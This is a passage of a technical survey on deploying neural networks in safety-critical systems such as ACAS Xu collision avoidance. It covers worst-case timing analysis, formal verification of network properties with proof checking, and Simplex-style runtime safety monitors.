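Many networks run inside general machine-learning software, which is much harder to analyse. TensorFlow Lite, popular on phones and small computers, needs an operating system and reclaims unused memory in the background. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020), Pearce, Yang and colleagues compared it on a Raspberry Pi with plain C code from their own generator. For a network with 24,320 connections, TensorFlow Lite was faster on average, at 0.096 milliseconds against 0.98 for the C code, but its slowest run in a million took 2.27 milliseconds against 1.40. For a tiny network of nine connections, TensorFlow Lite's slowest run took more than 500 times its average.

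Even a million runs can miss the worst case, so Pearce and colleagues also computed bounds for Patmos, a research processor designed to make timing analysis easy. Their larger network steers a model racing car that needs a new command every 100 milliseconds. On a 50 MHz Patmos, the bound was 82.83 milliseconds with fixed-point numbers, which store fractions as scaled integers. With floating-point numbers it was 3,235 milliseconds, partly because the running time of floating-point operations is hard to predict on Patmos. The controller could therefore meet its deadline only with fixed-point numbers, and the converted network may not compute what the trained one did. LeNet-5, a small image classifier with about 60,000 parameters, had a bound of 752 milliseconds in fixed point.

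The racing-car bound is about 170 cycles per connection. At that rate, an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 connections would take 44 milliseconds to evaluate, so this processor could guarantee about 22 evaluations a second. ACAS Xu may need hundreds, so this hardware may be too slow for it even though the analysis is easy.

ACETONE targets a faster processor, an ARM Cortex-A15. Its developers compared it with two other tools that generate C from networks, Keras2c and microTVM. (This Keras2c is unrelated to the Keras2C generator by Pearce and colleagues.) The test networks included one for ACAS Xu and several for images and sound. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, ACETONE's developers, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023), judged it competitive with such tools in WCET, measured running time, memory layout and preservation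 of the network's meaning. They acknowledged that the early version was inefficient on convolutional layers, which are common in image processing and slide a small grid of weights across the input.

A standard way to speed up a convolution is to rearrange it as a multiplication of two large matrices, which halved the measured running time on average. Another version, which cut the measured time by 98% on average, splits the matrices into blocks that suit the processor's caches and its vector registers, which hold several numbers at once. The developers had to write this fast routine themselves, partly in assembly language. Ordinary software would get such gains from an existing mathematical library and an optimizing compiler, but the available libraries do not meet avionics requirements, and the developers kept compiler optimization off so that the executable could be traced to the source.

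### Weights that do not fit in the cache

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If the data it needs isn't there, the read is a miss and the processor has to wait for slower memory. The first-level data cache on the ACETONE team's processor holds 32 KB, less than the 53,220 bytes of a single ACAS Xu network, so the processor has to fetch at least some of the weights again for every evaluation. The second-level cache holds 4 MB, enough for all 45 networks, but it discards data at random when it is full, which makes it very hard for an analyser to prove that a particular weight will still be there.

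If the analyser can't prove that data is in the cache, it has to assume a miss, and the bound grows. In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues analysed a network with about 3 million parameters that removes background noise from speech. On Patmos, the bound was 64.4 million cycles, while a measured run took 28.6 million. The analyser could not guarantee any data-cache hits, and the assumed misses made up 57% of the bound. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that the network meets its deadline, but they don't say what the deadline is. At 80 MHz, the bound is 0.8 seconds per frame of sound, but frames in live speech are usually at most tens of milliseconds apart.

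In *A predictable SIMD library for GEMM routines* (2024), De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, who develop ACETONE, describe a way to predict first-level cache misses much more closely. Their method uses the regular pattern in which matrix multiplication reads memory. The cache on their processor has 256 sets, and an item's address determines its set. If the rows of a matrix are certain distances apart, items from the same column compete for a few sets while the others stay empty. The developers therefore pad each row to an odd number of cache blocks. Because an odd number shares no factor with 256, reading down a column uses every set before reusing any.

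With a few more rules of this kind, their formulas overestimated the misses in the main routine by 5% on average and 13% at most. This accuracy removes much of the pessimism for the first-level cache, and the rules slowed the program by less than 5%. However, the developers left the second-level cache to future work and had not yet fed their counts into a WCET analyser.

### Sharing the work among several cores

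Larger networks can take too long on a single core. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to divide a network among several cores, with a schedule fixed before the program runs. They treat the network as a graph in which each layer is a node with a known WCET. Each link between two layers has a delay that applies only if they run on different cores. They then look for the schedule that finishes earliest.

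This problem is NP-complete, and exact methods slow down sharply as the graph grows. The team gave a constraint solver the rules for a valid schedule, stated more compactly than in earlier work: every layer runs at least once, a core runs one layer at a time, and no layer starts before its inputs arrive. Even so, the solver took 54 minutes or more on average for graphs with 50 nodes, and at 100 nodes it found no usable schedule within the one-hour limit.

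They also tried two quicker methods. Both rank each layer by the longest chain of work that remains after it, then repeatedly take the highest-ranked layer that is ready and place it on the core where it can start soonest. Insertion scheduling fills any idle gaps with smaller layers. Duplication scheduling can also run a layer on two cores, if computing its result twice is quicker than sending it between them. This second method took up to about two minutes per graph and, with many cores, came close to the solver's schedules, but the duplicates take up extra memory.

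The team used duplication scheduling to run an image network based on GoogLeNet on four cores.

| | One core (cycles) | Four cores (cycles) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCET bound, whole network | 29.0 billion | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| WCET bound, parallel part | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
| Measured, parallel part | 272 million | 186 million | 31% |

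Four cores saved only 8% because two large convolutions account for 83% of the single-core bound and have to run one after the other. The schedule treats a layer as indivisible, so all four cores compute both convolutions in full. Splitting these layers into smaller pieces should help, but it gives the scheduler many more nodes to place.

The team computed the bounds in the table for a different ARM chip from the one it took measurements on, because its analyser, OTAWA, has no model of the measured chip. The bounds are useful for comparing one core with four, but they can't show that the program would meet a deadline on the real board.

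Parallel code also loses some of the simplicity that made networks attractive. The cores exchange data through arrays and flags at fixed addresses, which needs only 24 extra variables for four cores. But a core that needs data waits in a loop until another core changes a flag. That loop has no constant bound of its own because its duration depends on when the other core finishes, so an engineer has to analyse all the cores together.

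The cores also share memory and slow each other down when they use it at the same time. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues assume that a margin added to each WCET will cover this interference, which they did not analyse. In their measurements, most layers took about as long as before, but the input layer went from 975,000 cycles to 3.34 million. That layer is a tiny part of this network's total, but a network that spends more of its time waiting for memory could need a much larger margin. Ten measured runs are too few to set a margin with confidence.

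### Accelerators

Most large networks run on graphics processors or other chips designed to do many multiplications at once. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) points out that designers have optimized these chips for average speed in ways that hinder timing analysis. Processors built for predictability are much slower. *ALADIN* (2026) describes predictable timing as particularly difficult to achieve on devices that combine different kinds of processor and have limited memory and power.

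The ACETONE team is interested in such hardware, and Pagetti (2023) lists an NVIDIA Xavier and a dedicated circuit for LeNet-5 among the group's targets, alongside the ARM processor. But Aït-Aïssa and colleagues think the aviation industry is not yet ready to put dedicated accelerators on board, so they turned to ordinary cores for small and medium-sized networks.

Hardware designers could remove part of the problem. *Work-in-Progress* proposes a processor with several cores and vector units, for which a compiler works out in advance when each core will read from and write to external memory. This fixed timetable would leave far less for an analyser to estimate. But developers would have to adopt a new processor, and the cost of certifying new hardware was one of the reasons for compressing the ACAS Xu table.

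### Networks that do not fit the pattern

A code generator can translate only the operations for which it has a template. ACETONE accepts feed-forward networks and lets users add templates, but each one is handwritten code that somebody has to check. The file format can also limit which networks can be translated. The speech network that Cerioli and colleagues used contains gated recurrent units, which carry information from one frame of sound to the next. The ONNX file format had no version of this unit for numbers stored as small integers, so the team rebuilt it by hand from simpler operations. The unit's memory use stayed fixed because the information it carries forward always has the same size.

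Static allocation is also harder to use in practice for very large networks. The generator used by Cerioli and colleagues can compile the weights into the program or load them into dynamically allocated memory. They recommend the first option for embedded systems, but note that it slows compilation considerably for large models, for which they consider dynamic allocation better.

Some architectures need more memory as their input gets longer. A network with attention, the mechanism used in today's large language models, compares every element of its input with every other. An input of 1,000 elements produces a million comparison scores, which take up 4 MB in single precision, and an input of 2,000 elements needs 16 MB. A program can save memory by computing the scores in pieces, but the number of multiplications still grows with the square of the length. Developers can restore fixed bounds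 by setting a maximum length. They then have to reserve enough memory and time in every cycle for an input of that length, and decide what the controller should do when an input exceeds it.

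## Third view: prove properties of the network itself

Predictable code can still give dangerous advice, and simulation catches only some of the errors. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that even 1.5 million simulated encounters can't rule out faulty behaviour in a network, because its inputs are continuous and there are always untested values between the tested ones.

Under the third view, engineers try to establish the missing link between requirements and behaviour after training. They write down what the network must do in some range of situations, then use a network verifier to try to prove that it does so for every input in that range.

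### The form of a property

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of a property for a network f:

x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

D_in is the set of inputs that the property covers, and D_out is the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier reports that the property holds, produces an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

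Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. In these networks the best advisory has the lowest score, the reverse of the convention in the dynamic programming equation above. Distances (ρ) are in feet, speeds (v) in feet per second and angles in radians. θ is the direction of the intruder and ψ is its heading, both relative to the aircraft's own heading.

Property φ1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. The score for "clear of conflict" must then stay below a fixed limit:

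ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60 ⟹ score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500

Property φ3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and approaching. The network must not advise "clear of conflict":

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest

Katz and colleagues exempted three networks from φ3. These networks handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more, so a turn may well be unnecessary.

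For image classifiers, the property to prove is usually of a different kind, called robustness. A network is robust at an image c if it gives the same answer for every image that differs from c by at most ε in each pixel.

### Bounding and splitting

A very small network is enough to show how verifiers work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2.

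The output is the distance between the two inputs, so it can't exceed 1. Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, finds a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats h1 and h2 as independent even though they can never both be positive.

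The remedy is to split the problem into two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so one split proves the property and gives the true bound.

A verifier can split the input range instead. When x1 is at most 0.5, interval bounds give h1 ≤ 0.5 and h2 ≤ 1. When x1 is at least 0.5, they give h1 ≤ 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5. In both halves y is at most 1.5, which is just enough to prove the property.

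Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Linear bound propagation uses lines like this one in place of fixed intervals. Here it gives h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. In the sum, x1 and x2 cancel out, which leaves y ≤ 1. The bounds are rarely this tight in larger networks. At z = 0 the line is at 0.5 while ReLU is at 0, and gaps like this accumulate from layer to layer. Smaller regions have smaller gaps, so verifiers use branch and bound, a procedure that bounds a region, splits it if the bound is too loose, and repeats.

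### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, delays splitting for as long as it can. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and allows them to be temporarily mismatched. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, brings the variables within their bounds, and Reluplex then corrects the mismatched pairs one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after correcting its pair five times. It also tightens the bounds as it goes, and splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

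Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 or 20 hidden units, while each ACAS Xu network has 300. The table shows five of the ten properties, with the total time for the queries that Reluplex answered.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: distant, slow intruder, so "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| φ2: distant, slow intruder, so "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | Holds for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
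| φ3: intruder close and head-on, so no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 8 hours |
| φ7: large vertical separation, so no strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| φ8: large vertical separation after a weak left turn, so "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The counterexample to φ8 revealed a real error in the network, whose output did not match the table it had learned from. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

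### Why the cost can explode

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes one of these two cases for every ReLU, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations, which is about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues proved that no clever method is likely to avoid this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks for true and false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

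1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for each of n clauses and add up the results, and the total reaches n only if every clause is satisfied. (A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody knows a method that is.

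This is the worst case. A ReLU needs a split only if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. The region in φ3 is small enough to fix the sign of many ReLU inputs in advance, so Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network. Property φ7 covers every direction and every distance up to about ten nautical miles, so it fixes the sign of far fewer inputs.

### Current tools

The strongest tools now combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. One of them, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of subregions at once, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

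Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 tools as of July 2026. α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. All three settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including φ7, within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The property holds in 139 of the queries and fails in 47. PyRAT settled dozens of them in under three seconds each. The hardware is much faster than in 2017, so better algorithms account for only part of the gain.

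The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on networks of different sizes.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
| Images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Images in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
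| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Difficulty evidently depends on more than size. Some of the VGG16 queries change only one pixel, which leaves most ReLUs settled, and the transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Difficulty also depends on how a network is written. One set of queries came from a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unsettled ReLUs, so that the same property becomes harder to prove.

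α,β-CROWN settled 63% of 60 image queries chosen to be difficult. But computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to checking such properties for a controller the size of an ACAS Xu network.

### Proofs that a small program can check

The argument for verification depends on verifiers being sound, meaning that whatever they report as proved is true. But verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, while an unfinished tool called Agate gave 955, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

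A false report of a violation is easy to catch because, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out, anyone can run the supposed counterexample through the network. A false report that a property holds may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported that all 200 of the vision-transformer properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could confirm only 123. The organizers penalize a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the queries where one was easy to find. ACT received full marks. It may be better at transformers, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the scores don't show whether all 200 of its results are correct.

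The direct remedy would be to prove the whole verifier correct, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes verifiers as too complex for that. A verifier can instead write out a proof of each result, which a much smaller program then checks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such proofs for Marabou, a successor to Reluplex.

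A proof has the shape of a tree, with a split at each branching point and a contradiction at the end of each branch. For the small network above, the proof of y ≤ 1.5 has one split and two branches. In the branch where x1 ≥ x2, suppose that y = x1 − x2 were at least 1.5. Adding up the three inequalities

x1 ≤ 1, −x2 ≤ 0, 1.5 ≤ x1 − x2

gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible. The verifier only has to record how many times to count each inequality (here, once). Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such numbers exist whenever the inequalities have no common solution. The checker confirms that the branches cover all cases and does the additions. A proof can also include lemmas, such as a tighter bound on one unit. According to *PICID* (2025), a lemma proved at one point in the tree applies to every branch below it.

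The first checker was an ordinary C++ program with rounded arithmetic, so its users had to trust that code instead. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a language with its own theorem prover, which provides formal guarantees for the checker, including a proof of Farkas's lemma. The replacement uses exact arithmetic, which is slow, so an earlier paper on the same project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), offers several modes that balance reliability against speed.

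Other groups have applied the idea more widely. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has the solver export its multipliers as exact fractions, so that the checker doesn't depend on which solver produced them. *TorchLean* (2026) takes bounds from untrusted outside tools and checks them in the theorem prover Lean. Verifiers construct different kinds of mathematical evidence, as *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) explains, so a checker for one tool won't necessarily work for another.

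Proofs can also be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network for φ1, and a proof in this style would have to account for each of them. A general method for keeping such proofs short would settle whether NP = coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory, so nobody expects such a method soon. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

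If a bug or a rounding error leads the verifier to report wrongly that a property holds, the check fails and the user gets a warning. With a checker, users don't have to trust the verifier's code, whoever wrote it. This matters more now that AI writes verifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up, was developed over two months with the coding agent Claude Code. A checker can't help when the verifier runs out of time, when someone has stated the wrong property, or when the network in the proof differs from the one on the aircraft. Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, which the aircraft's computer doesn't use.

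### From metres to normalized numbers

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, points out another weakness, which is that a verifier normally checks only the network and not the code that converts its inputs and outputs. Engineers state requirements in physical units, but a network usually receives normalized numbers, for example between −1 and 1. Ordinary code therefore converts the sensor readings before they reach the network and converts the network's output afterward.

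Komendantskaya's example is a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. The rear car is closing the gap p at a relative speed v and can brake at a rate B. Braking at B removes the closing speed over a distance of v²/(2B). At 10 metres per second, with B = 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. The car can therefore avoid a collision if

p > v²/(2B)

and the network brakes at B or harder. The example is deliberately simple, since a network that always brakes would satisfy the requirement.

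Suppose the conversion code maps gaps from 0 to 200 metres onto the range from −1 to 1, so a gap of 10 metres becomes −0.9. If whoever writes the property assumes a range of 0 to 100 metres, −0.9 stands for 5 metres. The verifier may then prove a true statement about the wrong gaps, and a proof checker would accept the proof.

Komendantskaya proposes to keep the program and its proofs together in one language, and to divide the argument into three parts:

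1. The network satisfies a property of normalized numbers.
2. Any network with that property, together with the conversion code, satisfies a property in physical units.
3. Any controller with that physical property makes the whole program safe.

A network verifier proves the first part. The other two need a more general theorem prover, and the third often involves how the machine moves over time. A language called Vehicle lets engineers state a property once and translates it for both kinds of tool. When Komendantskaya was writing, Vehicle supported only the network verifier Marabou and the theorem prover Agda, but proofs about moving vehicles need a prover that can handle differential equations.

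The car example is also hard for the verifiers. The condition on p contains v², so the inputs it covers don't form a simple box. The competition's original file format could not express many such conditions. A new version released in 2026 allows nonlinear conditions, and α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries in a new cruise-control benchmark that uses this version.

Even with the right tools, a network may fail a property because its developers didn't train it to satisfy any. Developers can add a penalty for violating the property to the training objective, and Vehicle can generate that penalty from the property. But training needs a penalty that changes smoothly, and logicians have no established way to translate "for every input" that is both smooth and faithful to its meaning. Developers therefore still have to verify the network after training.

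### What the properties leave out

A proof covers only the situations that someone thought to describe. Property φ7 gives the full range of distances, angles and speeds for the ACAS Xu networks. Property φ1 covers about one part in 5,000 of that range, and φ3 about one part in 40 million. These fractions are a crude measure because a head-on encounter matters more than most others, but φ3 isn't very reassuring even about those. Two aircraft that approach each other at a combined 1,940 feet per second from 1,800 feet apart will meet in less than a second, and ACAS Xu issues only one advisory per second. The proof doesn't cover the same encounter from 10,000 feet apart, where a turn could still help.

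Property φ1 is weak in a different way, because it limits the score for "clear of conflict" but doesn't require that score to be the best. A network could satisfy it and still advise an unnecessary turn. φ3 concerns the choice of advisory, but only for one exact situation at a time. ACAS Xu adds up scores over several likely situations, so it could still choose "clear of conflict" in flight even if φ3 holds for each of them.

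Some properties turn out to be wrong. After 35 of 36 networks had violated φ2, the developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. Verification was useful here because it exposed a mistaken expectation. But a violation isn't necessarily a fault, so a person who understands the system has to judge each one. The 2026 competition included 50 new ACAS Xu queries about monotonicity, which normally means that an output should move in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear whether these violations are a concern.

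ACAS Xu is also unusually convenient because it has five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe a dangerous region in one line. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so the properties specified for image networks tend to cover tiny changes to particular images. One benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

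A partial way around this is to put a second network in front of the controller to generate its input images. One competition benchmark does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The second network generates each image from the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so an engineer can again state a property in metres and degrees. Nine tools settled all 60 queries. However, the proofs apply only to images that the second network can generate, and a real runway may look different.

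## Fourth view: verify a small monitor and leave the controller unverified

A car can avoid hitting an obstacle if it always keeps enough distance to brake. A program can check this with a few multiplications, and the check is the same whether a person, a table or a neural network chose the car's speed. Under the fourth view, engineers use established methods to verify a small monitor like this one, and let the learned controller choose any action within the limits that the monitor enforces.

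The main attraction is that the verification work doesn't grow with the controller. Network verifiers can handle ACAS Xu but still fail on many queries about other networks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider vehicles and robots that use much larger models, such as those that interpret images and language together. They argue that verifying these models directly faces severe problems of scale and specification. They would leave the model untrusted and enforce safety while the machine is running.

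### The Simplex architecture

Most designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s to try out new controllers safely on critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, describe its three parts:

- The advanced controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe.
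- The fallback controller is simple enough to analyse and can return the machine to a safe state.
- The safety monitor applies a switching rule, which determines whose command reaches the actuators.

Nesti and colleagues built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorized arm has to keep upright. The advanced controller is a network with 769 parameters, and the fallback is a linear formula. The monitor computes an instability index, xᵀPx, where x lists the angles and angular speeds of the arm and the rod, and P is a fixed 4 × 4 grid of numbers. The index is 0 at perfect balance. As long as it stays below 1, the fallback should be able to recover. The monitor therefore switches from the network to the fallback when the index reaches 1, and switches back once the index has fallen below 0.1.

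The monitor also checks that the network has delivered a new command. In 10,000 measurements, a command took up to 3,976 microseconds to arrive, and a control cycle lasts only 4,000. If a command came late, the fallback would take over, so safety doesn't depend on a WCET for the network. The monitor took at most 0.4 microseconds to calculate the index.

Both controllers run on one chip, but a hypervisor, which divides a computer into separate virtual machines, keeps them apart. The network runs under Linux with three processor cores and 2 GB of memory. The monitor and the fallback run under a small real-time operating system with one core and 256 MB. Only this trusted virtual machine can access the sensors and the motor, so a fault in the network's software can't bypass the monitor.

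ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes this approach for aircraft. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. The standard calls the approach run-time assurance and the untrusted part a complex function. When a safety monitor detects that the aircraft is close to violating its limits, a switch passes control to a recovery function. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function need strong evidence of correctness, but the complex function can have less.

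### A monitor for stopping before an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Once per cycle of length T, the controller chooses an acceleration of at most A. The brakes can always slow the vehicle at a rate b. The monitor permits acceleration only if

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

The formula describes the worst case, in which the vehicle accelerates at A for the whole cycle and only then brakes. During the cycle it travels vT + AT²/2, and its speed rises to v + AT. Stopping from that speed takes a further distance of (v + AT)²/(2b). Multiplying out the square gives v²/(2b), the braking distance from the original speed, plus A/b times the distance travelled during the cycle. Adding the distance travelled during the cycle gives the formula.

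With v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the vehicle travels 1.01 metres during the cycle and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.40 metres to stop, so the monitor requires 11.41 metres in total. With a slower controller whose cycle lasts half a second, the requirement would rise to 17.35 metres.

One check per cycle is enough because the distance to the obstacle never falls below the vehicle's braking distance, v²/(2b). If the monitor permits acceleration, the formula ensures that the vehicle will still have that distance at the end of the cycle. Otherwise the vehicle brakes, and the distance to the obstacle shrinks as fast as the braking distance. For example, when the vehicle is 12 metres from the obstacle, it may accelerate, and it ends the cycle 10.99 metres away, moving at 10.2 m/s. Accelerating again would require 11.85 metres, so the monitor applies the brakes, and the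 vehicle stops 59 centimetres short of the obstacle.

This proof holds for any controller, including a broken one. Proving that a particular network keeps the vehicle safe would require analyzing the network and the vehicle together.

### VeriPhy: from a proved model to machine code

A correct formula can still become an incorrect program. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, present a chain of tools that carries a safety proof from a model of the machine down to the monitor's machine code. Their main example is a robot whose controller sets its speed directly. It may drive at any speed up to V if the obstacle is at least εV away, where ε is the longest time between decisions. Otherwise it has to stop. The chain has four steps, each with its own assumptions:

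1. Engineers describe the robot and its surroundings in differential dynamic logic, which combines program steps with differential equations. They then prove the model safe in a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly and that the obstacle stays still.
2. A tool called ModelPlex derives two checks from the model and its proof. The control monitor tests each proposed speed and substitutes zero if the speed isn't allowed. The plant monitor compares successive sensor readings with the model. A further proof shows that the robot stays safe with any controller, provided that the plant monitor detects no violation.
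3. The checks use real numbers, so, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, a processor can't run them directly without error. VeriPhy replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers. If the bounds are too far apart to decide whether an action is safe, the robot uses the fallback. A proof in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL shows that any check that succeeds with bounds also holds for the real numbers. It assumes that the true sensor values lie within the bounds.
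4. The monitor becomes a program in CakeML, a functional programming language with a certified compiler. Proofs in another theorem prover, HOL4, connect the program to the checks and the machine code to the program. They assume that the drivers report the right sensor values and carry out commands correctly, and that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory.

Users also have to trust some of the tools, including the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines), a handwritten parser, an arithmetic solver, and some definitions translated by hand from one prover to the other.

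CakeML fits poorly with static allocation. Its programs request memory as they run, and a garbage collector reclaims what they no longer need. The correctness theorem therefore allows the machine code to exit if it runs out of memory, which would leave a moving vehicle without its monitor. Bohrer and colleagues run the collector in every cycle to make the timing more predictable, but they don't compute a WCET. If a cycle takes longer than ε, the plant monitor detects this only afterwards. They suggest generating code without dynamic allocation in future. Another possibility is Pancake, a systems programming language. According to *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025), Pancake's certified compiler reuses the lower parts of the CakeML compiler.

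Bohrer and colleagues tested the velocity monitor on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. A cycle took 180–220 milliseconds, mostly because of the distance sensor's software, so εV was 5.5 centimetres. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. A well-behaved controller never violated the control monitor. When a faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from it and stopped the robot about 2.6 centimetres away. In simulation, the plant monitor also detected obstacles that moved towards the robot and large sensor disturbances, both of which break the model's assumptions.

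These tests show that the monitor can run on cheap hardware without constant false alarms, but the robot moved slowly enough that treating its stops as instant was a reasonable approximation. Its sensor could be off by 3 centimetres and detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. The implementation treats readings as exact, so the team kept a margin of about 3 centimetres for errors, but no margin can compensate for an obstacle that the sensor misses. VeriPhy has also produced monitors for a train and for a vehicle with controlled acceleration, as in the stopping formula, but the robot tests didn't cover these. WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work to make the method more robust and extend it to more models.

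### ACAS Xu networks with stored exceptions

ACAS Xu has no safety condition as simple as a stopping distance, because the effect of a turn depends on what the other aircraft does. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the original table as the standard of correct behaviour. Its hybrid controller runs a network wherever the network provably agrees with the table, and keeps table entries for other situations.

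To find those situations, they divided the inputs into boxes with neighbouring grid points as corners. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network could give only advisories that the table gives at one of the corners. If the proof failed, the box went on a list. In flight, a small module checks whether the current situation falls in a listed box. If it does, the controller uses the table entries. Otherwise, it runs the network.

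The proofs cover whole boxes, so they also apply between grid points. In about 13% of boxes, the corners have different advisories and the network may give any of them, so the proofs are less strict there. Covering all five numerical inputs would take about 37 million boxes. Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed that the aircraft had already lost vertical separation, which left 304,000. A fast verifier settled most of these in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact verifiers took another 48 to 63 hours on the rest.

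Each listed box takes 24 bytes. With the networks that Katz and colleagues had verified, the list took 974 kB, or about 40,600 boxes. With two sets of networks that Damour and colleagues had trained to match the table as closely as possible, it took only about 4 kB. If failures were equally common at every speed, a list for all speeds would take nearly 200 MB for the older networks and less than 1 MB for the newer ones, so the memory saved depends heavily on how well the networks fit the table.

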